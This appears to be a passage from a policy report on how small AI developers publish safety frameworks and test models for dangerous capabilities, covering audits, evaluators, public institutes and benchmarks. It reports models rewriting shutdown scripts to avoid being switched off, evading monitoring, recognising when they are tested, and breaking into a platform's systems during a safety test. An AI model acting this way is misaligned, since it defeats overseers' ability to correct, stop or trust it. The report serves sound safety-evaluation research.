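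A small developer could copy many of these clauses in a few weeks, especially those on governance, where combining the best existing answers would give a score of 75% and the median company scores 20%. Keeping the promises would take much longer. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company behind the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious promises because nobody expects it to act on them soon.

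The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies, including two of the small signatories, Zhipu and Mistral. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, xAI a D, Zhipu a D- and Mistral an F. The institute attributes Zhipu's higher grade largely to Chinese regulation, so the grade doesn't mean that Zhipu kept its promise better than Mistral. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, got a D- and an F, so signing seems to have made no visible difference for Zhipu and Mistral.

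### Whether the companies acted on their frameworks

A framework is useful only if the company then runs the tests. The clearest documented failure is by a large developer, xAI. It had promised to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card.

The smaller companies made fewer promises that outsiders could check. G42 sends its evaluation results to its own executives every six months, but its framework has no firm commitment to publish them. Magic's includes little about sharing information with outsiders. Cohere promises to publish results, but the example it gives is a bias benchmark, which doesn't measure whether a model could help with a cyberattack. The Future of Life Institute's index doesn't cover Magic, Cohere, Naver or G42, so it can't fill this gap. It is much easier to tell from public records what these four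 companies' documents say than what testing they have done.

None of the four smaller companies had withdrawn its framework by December 2025. They don't appear to have revised their frameworks either, since METR listed updates only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. A framework that hasn't been revised since 2024 may not be in use.

All the documented cases of weakened commitments involve large developers. In its final framework, xAI says it "may" do several things that it said it would do in the draft. Google DeepMind removed the numbers from some of its thresholds. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, though it explained why at length. The Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause. Outsiders follow these companies much more closely than they follow Magic or Naver, so they could miss a similar change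 by a small company. Some revisions also add commitments, such as the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers loss of control when the first did not.

Inflection comes closest to being a small company that gave up its safety plans because it had left the frontier, though it never published a framework that it could withdraw. Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff in March 2024, two months before Inflection signed the commitments. A company in that position might reasonably see no point in a document about frontier models, though that would make it odd that Inflection signed.

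### Whether size explains the record

Size does seem to matter. Two of the seven small companies published a framework, compared with ten of the twelve larger ones. If seven companies were picked at random from these nineteen, the chance that only two or fewer had published would be about 3%. (This leaves out the Technology Innovation Institute, which isn't a company.)

That result is fragile, however. xAI was much smaller when it signed than when the framework was due, and counting it as a small company raises the figure to about 7%. Nationality matters more, because three of the five small companies that published nothing are Chinese, and no Chinese signatory published a framework. Without those three, two of the four remaining small companies published, and the chance of a result at least that poor is 24%. The Future of Life Institute criticises Zhipu for leaving safety largely to government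 regulation, and that would explain its missing framework at least as well as a shortage of staff would.

Lack of money is a poor explanation for the missing safety frameworks. Magic wrote one with at most a couple of hundred employees. Anthropic had only a few hundred staff when it published the industry's first framework, which METR dates to September 2023.

Small companies could also use a free example framework that METR wrote for developers behind the frontier. It begins with low-cost evaluations and adds thorough ones only when the company's models catch up. A company like Inflection could have kept its promise to publish a framework by releasing a lightly edited version.

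Mistral's record also suggests a lack of willingness. The Future of Life Institute sent the companies it graded a 34-question questionnaire about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use and safety practices. Zhipu answered it, but Mistral did not, although filling in a questionnaire takes a few days at most. The institute also says that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks from frontier AI, and a company with that view has little reason to write a framework even if it easily could.

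These examples don't prove that small companies can meet all of the Seoul commitments, because publishing a framework is the cheapest part. Magic could write a threshold involving $1 million of computing without paying for the test, and Cohere avoided the most expensive tests by leaving those risks out of its framework. Other companies may have published no framework partly because they were worried about cost, since publishing a threshold invites questions about whether the company has tested for it.

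Signing was also voluntary, so developers who disliked the idea could stay out, as DeepSeek did. Magic had already written its framework when it joined in February 2025, so that framework is little evidence that the commitments persuaded small companies to write one. The share of small developers in general who would publish a framework voluntarily is therefore probably lower than two in seven, though a much larger share could probably do so if a law required it.

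## What Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish about the safety of their models

Mistral, DeepSeek and the Beijing company Moonshot AI all release open-weight models, but by mid-2026 Mistral and DeepSeek had published almost no results of dangerous-capability tests. Much of the public evidence about the dangers of Moonshot's Kimi models comes from British and American government testers. In the autumn of 2026, DeepSeek paid for a broad outside assessment of one of its models, so a company of its size can arrange thorough testing.

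### Small companies with large models

In 2025 each of the three companies had between about 150 and several hundred employees, while Google's parent company had well over 100,000. Their financial resources are much larger than their headcounts suggest. IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3* reports that Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, at a valuation of €11.7 billion, and borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install 13,800 Nvidia chips near Paris. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Moonshot's investors include Alibaba.

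The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion Mistral raised, and got about 11% of the company. EU law would start adding ASML's staff to Mistral's only at a 25% stake, so Mistral's size class depends on its own staff and finances.

Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot build large models. Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Assuming each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, the cluster would need about 30 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about ten months to reach California's 10^26. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training would reach the EU threshold after about 34 trillion tokens. Large 4 may well be above the EU threshold but is probably below California's.

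DeepSeek's recent models are V4 Pro, which it updated in August, and V4.1 Flash, from September. Moonshot's latest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3.

### What the companies report themselves

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, a model from the first half of 2026, shows what a large developer publishes. For its safety index, the Future of Life Institute broke this report down by type of risk:

- In biology, OpenAI used 350 unpublished virology questions, 108 questions on laboratory protocols that 19 people with doctorates had also answered, and several other tests.
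- For cyberattacks, it had the model attack 15 simulated networks and look for flaws in widely used software.
- For AI research, it gave the model 41 real bugs from its own experiments and 20 problems that had each delayed a project by at least a day.

OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 at its "High" level for biology and cyberattacks but below it for AI self-improvement. Five outside organisations also tested the model. SecureBio covered biology, the security company Irregular and Britain's AISI covered cyberattacks, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covered both. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage.

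The institute lists biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI research and scheming as "Not Mentioned" for both DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3. But it does the same for Qwen 3.5 Max, which comes from Alibaba, one of the largest companies in China. Z.ai, a small Chinese developer, reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but the institute didn't count the result because Z.ai hadn't presented it as a risk assessment.

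The institute works mostly from public documents, so a blank entry doesn't prove that the company ran no tests. DeepSeek's technical papers are largely about engineering. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, is subtitled *Pushing the Limits of KV Cache Compression*, which refers to shrinking the working memory a model needs for long texts.

Mistral has published more about Large 4, mainly about cybersecurity. The model solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from security competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of the same tasks on Claude Opus 4.7 and reported a 96% success rate in its safety documentation, whereas Mistral presents its score as a reason to buy the model. The two companies ran nearly the same test, so Mistral has the staff and computing power for this part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. It would also have to judge how much the ability would help an attacker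 and decide at what score it would hold the model back.

On another test, which asks a model to reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it, Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral argues that defenders need a model that will do this work. That is a fair point, since a security team often has to prove that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it, but an attacker needs the same skill.

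Mistral released the preview on 6 October and the weights about three weeks later. In between, it gave cybersecurity companies, selected partners and state authorities a less restricted version so they could look for problems. This is a sensible precaution that requires few resources from a small company, because the partners do much of the work. However, Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, and its score on a benchmark of command-line work rose from 28% to 41%. Any partner who tested only the preview tested a noticeably weaker model than the one now available to download.

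When it released the model's weights, Mistral also published a refusal rate of 96.6% for malicious cyber requests. This was the highest rate it had measured among open models, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The figure describes the model as Mistral released it, but users can modify the model.

Such a figure can mean little if the model users receive has been altered. In November 2026, the computing company Prime Intellect was running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for its customers when an intruder replaced it with a publicly available copy that had its refusals removed. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, the altered copy refused almost none of the harmful requests in three standard tests, while its scores on two capability benchmarks were unchanged. Two of the three tests also supplied prompts for the evaluation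 behind Mistral's 96.6%.

### The assessment DeepSeek paid for

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the broadest public safety test of a model from any of the three companies. DeepSeek commissioned it from Concordia, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings.

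Concordia tested V4 Pro, with and without additional guardrails, for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with DeepSeek's April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and best closed models.

The model could help someone find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human experts' scores on some biology benchmarks and might help a user with laboratory troubleshooting. In tests of loss of control, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

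Concordia AI urges caution about the shutdown result because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. It might behave better or worse when it doesn't recognise a test. The testers also checked their logs for refusals and shortcuts that could distort the scores.

A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported, citing a Chinese AI safety group, that DeepSeek's latest model had better safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring. The two accounts may rest on the same tests, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

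Concordia tested V4 Pro through an online interface and did not modify its weights. This is an important limitation for an open-weight model, because someone who downloads a copy and retrains it, for example on biology papers, may get it to do more than Concordia did. The EU code calls for developers to test for that.

Concordia also published its results late. If the number in the model's name is its release date, the delay was fifteen weeks, and DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash in the meantime. In a comparison that Mistral published, V4.1 Flash scored highest of seven open models at finding and repairing software flaws, so a cyber assessment would matter most for that model.

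Still, five people wrote the assessment. If all five had worked on it full-time for the fifteen weeks, their labour would have cost about $430,000 at the $300,000 a year assumed in the earlier budget. This estimate is rough, since others may have helped and Chinese salaries are probably lower, but a company that can train a frontier-scale model can easily afford that amount.

### What government testers found

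CAISI has tested the main Chinese open-weight models since 2025. That year it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release.

By May 2026 DeepSeek had caught up with American developers on cost. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it on price, and found V4 Pro cheaper for the same work on five of seven benchmarks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the task.

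The gap was smaller for Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI described GLM-5.2's safeguards and security as mixed.

GPT-5.5 was available by early June 2026, and OpenAI rated it "High" for both biology and cyberattacks. If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind, one of them should match GPT-5.5 by roughly February 2027. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model with that rating, but an open-weight developer can't maintain them when the model runs on other people's computers.

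CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that measures how well a model turns software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was far behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with the attacks. Mistral had measured a 94% refusal rate for the same model using short standard prompts, so a high score on such prompts doesn't carry over to long technical tasks.

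The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview had completed in three of ten attempts. The testers gave K3 initial access to the network, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. This is weak evidence that K3 is worse than Mythos at such attacks, because Mythos would lead by at least this much about 29% of the time even if both models had the same chance of success. The ExploitBench results are better evidence of a gap.

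CAISI, an American agency, and Concordia, a Chinese organisation working for DeepSeek, both found V4 Pro behind the best closed models. Readers might suspect CAISI of underrating competitors of American companies, but Concordia is unlikely to share that bias. Neither group claims that the models are harmless.

### Whether safety scores follow size

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in mid-2026, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. It did not grade Moonshot. In the table, "current harms" covers safety benchmarks and real incidents, and "risk assessment" covers testing for dangerous capabilities.

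| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The three smaller companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, averaged 0.56, and the other six averaged 1.63. If size had no effect, three companies picked at random would rank this low only about 5% of the time. But two of the three are Chinese, and Alibaba, a very large Chinese company, scored no better than Z.ai. Among the larger companies, Anthropic came first, though it is far smaller than Google, Meta or Alibaba.

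Z.ai also scored above xAI, which has much more money. It did better than Meta on current harms, partly because Meta has billions of users and so more opportunities to cause harm. The graders marked Meta down for its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury verdict. A small developer with a less popular product would have to do something much worse to face a verdict like that.

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's framework does not suit its approach to developing AI, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. The objection has some force for questions about monitoring users, which open-weight developers mostly can't do, but much less for dangerous-capability tests, which they can run before release as easily as other developers can.

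Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures openness in general. In the December 2025 edition, the *Mistral Transparency Report* scores the company zero on disclosing how it acquires training data. Mistral's stated policy is to keep its training data and methods secret. An outside safety tester who doesn't know whether the training data included virology papers has a harder time deciding what to test for.

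### A public model with a core team of 23

The Swiss project Apertus has a smaller core team than Mistral but publishes far more about its models. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL lead the project with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists a core team of 23 people and more than 90 other contributors, many of them at the same institutions.

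Before the release, the team tested the models by hand in nine areas. These included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, support for insurgents, disinformation, sexual abuse and harmful health advice. They also ran automated safety benchmarks and checked how often the models refused harmless requests.

The tests covered an impressive range of nine areas, but they were fairly light. The account of all nine takes up about three pages, while OpenAI's account of biology alone for GPT-5.5 takes up eight. Testing by hand can show that a model gives dangerous answers, but not how much the model would help a determined attacker over months of work.

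Light testing is reasonable for this model. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the project probably had no legal duty to test for weapons capabilities. Xu and colleagues also released the training data, the code and versions of the model saved during training, so another group could repeat their benchmarks or check when in training a behaviour appeared.

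Apertus shows that a small public team can cover a wide range of risks and report openly on its work. It is weaker evidence of what the same team could do with a model as capable as Kimi K3, because such a model would need much deeper tests in each of the nine areas.

### Why the reports are so thin

Mistral could easily afford the tests. The $1.8 million testing budget from the earlier example is about 0.2% of what the company borrowed for chips in March 2026, and the version with a laboratory trial is about 0.4%. Cost probably doesn't explain Alibaba's blank entries in the safety index either, since Alibaba can clearly afford a set of virology questions.

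A shortage of specialists is more plausible, particularly in biology. The engineers who build a company's products can also test programming and hacking, which may be one reason Mistral reports so much more on cybersecurity. Few of them could judge whether an answer about a virus is dangerous. But DeepSeek got around this by hiring Concordia, and the other companies could do something similar.

National rules probably have a large effect on what Chinese developers test. Companies must carry out security assessments and register their services, and can face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule deals specifically with frontier risks. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends testing for loss of control and weapons knowledge, but companies can ignore it without penalty. A Chinese developer with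 a small safety team therefore has good reason to spend its time on the tests that regulators check.

European law may explain why DeepSeek went further. The title of Concordia's report uses the EU's term "systemic risk", and the report's five areas are close to the four that the EU code makes compulsory. Concordia's testers had taken part in the European AI Office's workshop on external evaluators. The EU began enforcing its rules in August 2026, the same month that appears in the model's name. DeepSeek may have wanted something to show the Commission, or it may have had business customers in mind.

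Mistral seems to publish so little for commercial reasons rather than because of regulation, since it works under the strictest rules of the three developers. Those rules let it report to the AI Office in private, which removes a reason to publish but doesn't prevent it. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the company is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed models.

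That worry has a basis. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Mistral sells independence from such decisions, so it has little to gain from publishing evidence that its own model might be too dangerous to release. It does publish high cybersecurity scores, which benefit it much more.

### Whether others can do the testing after release

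Developers of open-weight models can argue that they don't need to do all the testing themselves. Once the weights are public, any university or government can test the model and publish the results without the developer's permission. Testers can also remove the model's refusals to see what it is capable of. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 and published the results 22 days after the model's release. With a closed model, outside testers depend on the company for access and often for payment.

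This advantage means the public can end up knowing more about an open model than a closed one. But the developer can't act on what the testers find in copies that people have already downloaded. If OpenAI learns that a model helps people make viruses, it can switch the model off or add filters the same day, whereas Z.ai could do nothing about the copies of GLM-5.2 downloaded in those 22 days.

Apertus asks users to accept its rules before they download the models, which lets the project send them updates and could let it warn them about a danger. A hospital or a software company would probably respond by installing a safer version, but a warning wouldn't stop someone who wants the dangerous one.

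Outside testers also choose which models to test. CAISI concentrates on prominent Chinese models, so a less famous release may get no thorough test from anyone. Open models also change after release as users retrain and combine them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist on which developers would record whether they repeated their safety tests after each major change and whether further training can remove the safeguards. A small developer that had done the tests could fill it in within a day or so. But benchmark results are optional, so a developer could also complete it with very little evidence.

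A developer can get most of the benefit of outside testing by offering the model online first and releasing the weights later. Mistral released Large 4's weights three weeks after offering the model online, and Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights only after CAISI and AISI had made a preliminary assessment. The EU code recommends twenty business days for external evaluation, slightly longer than Mistral's gap, so allowing the full period would delay the weights by only about a month. The approach works only if the developer stops improving the model during testing and is willing to withhold the weights if the results are bad.

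How much this caution matters depends on what people can already download. If Concordia's results are right, V4 Pro gave attackers little that they couldn't get from another open model, so a late assessment did little harm. The developer of the most capable open model can't make that argument. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out, but its assessment arrived three weeks after the release, too late to affect it.

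## Whether external evaluators, public institutes and free tools can fill the gap

For help with testing, a small developer can hire outside evaluators, download free software and tests, or hope that a government institute chooses to test its model. The example company could afford a basic outside audit, and free software would save it a lot of engineering work. Help with testing for biological weapons and loss-of-control risks is much scarcer. Public institutes have mostly tested models from leading developers and prominent Chinese ones.

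### What an outside audit costs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit. The higher the level, the less auditors have to take on trust.

At the lowest level, a small team spends a few weeks to a few months on one model. It runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, with and without the developer's safety filters, reads some internal documents and interviews key staff. At the second level, auditors check the company's statements against direct evidence. They read samples of the training logs, repeat some of the company's own evaluations and look for signs that the model deliberately did badly. Such an audit can expose a company that reported only its favourable results.

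Auditors at the third level stay for several years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything. The fourth level adds short-notice inspections and technical checks on the chips, so even a company determined to deceive its auditors would struggle to hide a training run. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible, and didn't expect either before 2027.

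| Level | Typical length | What it can still miss | Estimated cost | Share of $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | 0.5–1% |
| 2, moderate | Several months | Secret training runs; problems outside the samples | $1 million or more | 1.7% or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | 5–8% at $3–5 million |
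| 4, very high | Continuous | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | 5–8% at $3–5 million |

Brundage and colleagues give these estimates "with very high uncertainty", and some of them work for organisations that would benefit if audits became common. But the range for the lowest level is plausible, since it would pay for four to eight specialists for three months at the $300,000 a year assumed earlier.

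An audit at this level raises the example company's testing budget from $1.8 million to between $2.1 million and $2.4 million, or about 4% of its yearly spending. The company spends $5 million of its investors' money a month, so a month's delay could cost it more than the audit fee.

The cheapest audit is weakest at getting the best performance out of a model, which is where a small developer is most likely to need help. An audit that relies on standard methods may miss the same abilities that the company's own team lacks the skill to find.

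It isn't clear that the example company would need an audit under this proposal. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for developers whose models are at most a year behind the best, and say the most advanced of these developers should soon move to the second level. They also wrote mainly about closed models. For an open-weight model, auditors would have less of an online service to monitor, but would need to test what happens when somebody trains the model further. OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its assessment of how far further training could increase the dangerous abilities of its open-weight model gpt-oss.

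### Who the evaluators work for

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes probably employ only a few hundred people full-time to test frontier AI for safety. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20.

There may be enough evaluators for basic audits. If there are 300 and an audit at the lowest level takes one person-year, they could complete 300 audits a year by doing nothing else. They do have other work, but far fewer than 300 developers are near the frontier. Brundage and colleagues also think evaluators could cover most developers at the lower levels, especially if they recruited more academics.

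A developer may need several contracts, though, because the EU code calls for an external evaluator for each risk and the evaluators specialize. Apollo mainly tests for deception and SecureBio for biological risks. Four contracts at $300,000 each would cost the example company 2% of its yearly spending.

Some of the best-known evaluators also can't be hired. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which took no part. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR free access to their models, but METR accepts no payment for this work, so a small developer can't buy an evaluation from it.

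A developer with a small staff can still get an external evaluation. Anthropic was small when METR first tested Claude in 2023, but its model was among the best. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators choose work partly by how risky a model seems and how much they could learn from it. A small developer with a leading open-weight model would interest them on both counts. One with a middling model would probably have to go to a commercial evaluator or to an organisation that accepts a fee, as DeepSeek did with Concordia.

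Even evaluators of the largest developers' models are short of time. Some testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) get only days with a model before its release, down from weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. An open-weight developer can easily remove that limit by giving evaluators the weights, if somebody pays for the computing.

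Paying an evaluator can also threaten its independence. In financial auditing, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees can count as such a threat. An evaluation company with twenty specialists might need $6 million a year to cover their cost, so a single $600,000 audit would provide 10% of its revenue. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit. They also want research into other ways to pay, such as through insurers or an industry levy. A levy that rose with revenue would especially help small developers, because large ones would pay most of it.

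Ordinary computer security is much easier to buy. Many firms offer standard security certificates and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a client's systems. A small AI developer can use the same services as other software companies, though they are less developed for problems specific to AI, such as protecting model weights.

### What public institutes have done for small developers

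Public institutes could be the cheapest source of expert testing, since taxpayers fund them. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, more than the example company's total spending. CAISI is substantially smaller.

A developer can't order a test from AISI or CAISI. In the pre-release tests that Brundage and colleagues describe, the institutes tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic by agreement with the companies, which then fixed some of the problems the institutes found.

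Moonshot is the closest to a small developer among the known cases. Both institutes assessed its Kimi K3 before the weights were released. If the model was already online by then, they could have tested it without Moonshot's agreement. CAISI tested models from DeepSeek and Z.ai after their release. None of these cases involves a small American or European developer. This focus is a sensible use of scarce staff if the aim is to track the most dangerous models, but it gives the example company little reason to expect help.

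The best public evidence of what help the AI Office could give small firms in Europe comes from three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten government institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did and found that the AI Office ran tests that others had designed. The office therefore has some ability to run models, but providing biology and cybersecurity specialists to test a company's unreleased model would require much more. Developers may also hesitate to ask for help from an office that can investigate them, although they already have to send it their test results.

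California has planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute, partly to support safety testing. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 assigns the design to a 14-member consortium and calls for a cluster with its own expert staff, within the University of California if possible. The consortium can start only once lawmakers provide the money, and its plan is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the entry *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* in the state's register of reports listed no plan.

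CalCompute has therefore provided no computing so far. Even if it opened to commercial developers, free computing would save the example company at most 19% of its $1.8 million testing budget, because computing accounts for only about $340,000 of it.

### Free software

AISI helps small developers most through Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. The tester supplies the tasks, chooses which tools the model may use and sets a scoring rule. Inspect runs the test, records every attempt and can confine an AI agent to an isolated environment. It saves a small developer much of the set-up work, as does Princeton's free software for agent benchmarks.

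The free tools don't fit together well. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a November 2024 meeting in San Francisco of more than 45 researchers and practitioners. The paper finds that many safety tools duplicate one another and often don't work together, so developers spend more time and money. This mainly affects companies that build on open models, because closed models usually come with some safety filters. The paper also finds few safety tests for languages other than English, or for images and sound.

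Testing software also can't replace the people who secure the test environment and watch what the agent does. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test, Axios reports. If OpenAI had trouble containing its models, a company of 60 people should be careful about giving a capable agent hacking tasks on a default installation.

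### What the popular benchmarks leave out

A small developer might hope to meet the EU code's testing requirements with well-known public benchmarks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how much of the code's subject matter these benchmarks cover. They chose five benchmarks from those reported by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, excluding any that measured only technical skills such as coding or mathematics. They then added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 questions by experts. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions.

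The team then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort every question by the abilities and tendencies that the EU code lists for developers to consider, such as skill at cyberattacks or a tendency to seek power. There were far too many questions to sort by hand. To check the model's labels, experts labelled 597 of the questions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

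Finally, the team decided which abilities and tendencies contribute to each of the EU's four compulsory risks, because the code doesn't specify this. A question can count towards more than one risk.

| Risk | Questions that count towards it | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
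| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy; none on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

The last column is the most useful for a developer. Most of the questions on manipulation concern false statements and social bias, so that risk is less well covered than it appears. A model that never invents a fact could still be very good at talking people into things. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 count as tests of whether the model shares human values. Most of those come from philosophy exams on ethical theories, and a model could answer all of them correctly and still resist being shut down.

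The study's percentages are less reliable than the gaps it found. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, provides 115,700 of the study's questions, but Hugging Face gives MMLU's size as 14,000. Prandi and colleagues therefore probably included practice material that developers don't use for testing. Counting only the 14,000 would change every percentage in the table, but there would still be no questions about evading oversight.

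The study also doesn't rule out suitable public tests, because Prandi and colleagues deliberately chose the benchmarks that large companies reported most often and left out specialised and confidential tests. A small developer can choose better public tests, such as Cybench for hacking, LAB-Bench for biology and PaperBench for AI research.

Another public test, METR's RE-Bench, gives a model up to eight hours on each of seven AI research tasks. One pass costs $140 to $840 in chip time, according to Hugging Face. Human experts have already made 71 attempts at these tasks, so the example company might not need its own comparison group for AI research, which would save it $48,000.

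A company that chose its public tests well would still learn little about whether its model evades oversight, because testers usually have to study that by setting up a realistic situation and watching what the model does. The company would also miss the most sensitive biology questions, because developers such as OpenAI do not publish theirs.

Public cybersecurity tests are becoming too easy for the best models. Axios reports that Cisco built its own benchmark for its new security models because it couldn't find a good enough one elsewhere. This problem matters less to a developer whose model still fails the public tests.

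Public questions can also end up in training data. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model trained on the answers looks more dangerous than it is, which may waste the developer's time but doesn't put anybody at risk. In a test of refusals, such a model can look safer than it is. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are also learning to recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves better during tests is a much more serious problem, and a small team that runs only standard questions is unlikely to notice it.

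### Sharing results

Hugging Face points out that large developers, universities, auditors and journalists often pay to run the same benchmark on the same model. The EvalEval Coalition has therefore created a common format for results, called Every Eval Ever. Users can convert logs from Inspect and other tools into this format, and anyone can add results to a public collection.

Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result just twice would save more than every method of shortening benchmarks combined. This seems too optimistic for agent benchmarks, because using a result twice halves the cost per use, while selecting tasks by difficulty already cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

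A small developer would save even less, because nobody else has results for its unreleased model. It would benefit mainly when it needs scores for other models. For example, a company on the EU's "similarly safe" route might find its reference model's scores in the public collection.

Hazardous content limits what developers can share. Other testers learn most from complete logs, but the logs of a biology test may contain instructions for making a virus. If a developer published only the scores from such tests, outsiders couldn't check whether it had tried hard enough to get good answers out of the model.

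### Pooling tests and evaluators

Small developers could jointly pay for tests that none of them would build alone. One customer wanted the evaluation company EquiStamp to make a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's head, Chris Canal, told Axios that his team would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

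A test with twenty flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million, or up to 3.3% of the example company's yearly spending. If ten developers split the cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000.

The partners would then own a collection of working attacks on other people's software. If each partner kept a copy, ten companies would have to protect it. Keeping the flaws secret would also stop software makers from fixing them, while reporting them would eventually ruin the test. A single evaluator could at least hold the only copy, test every partner's model and send back the scores.

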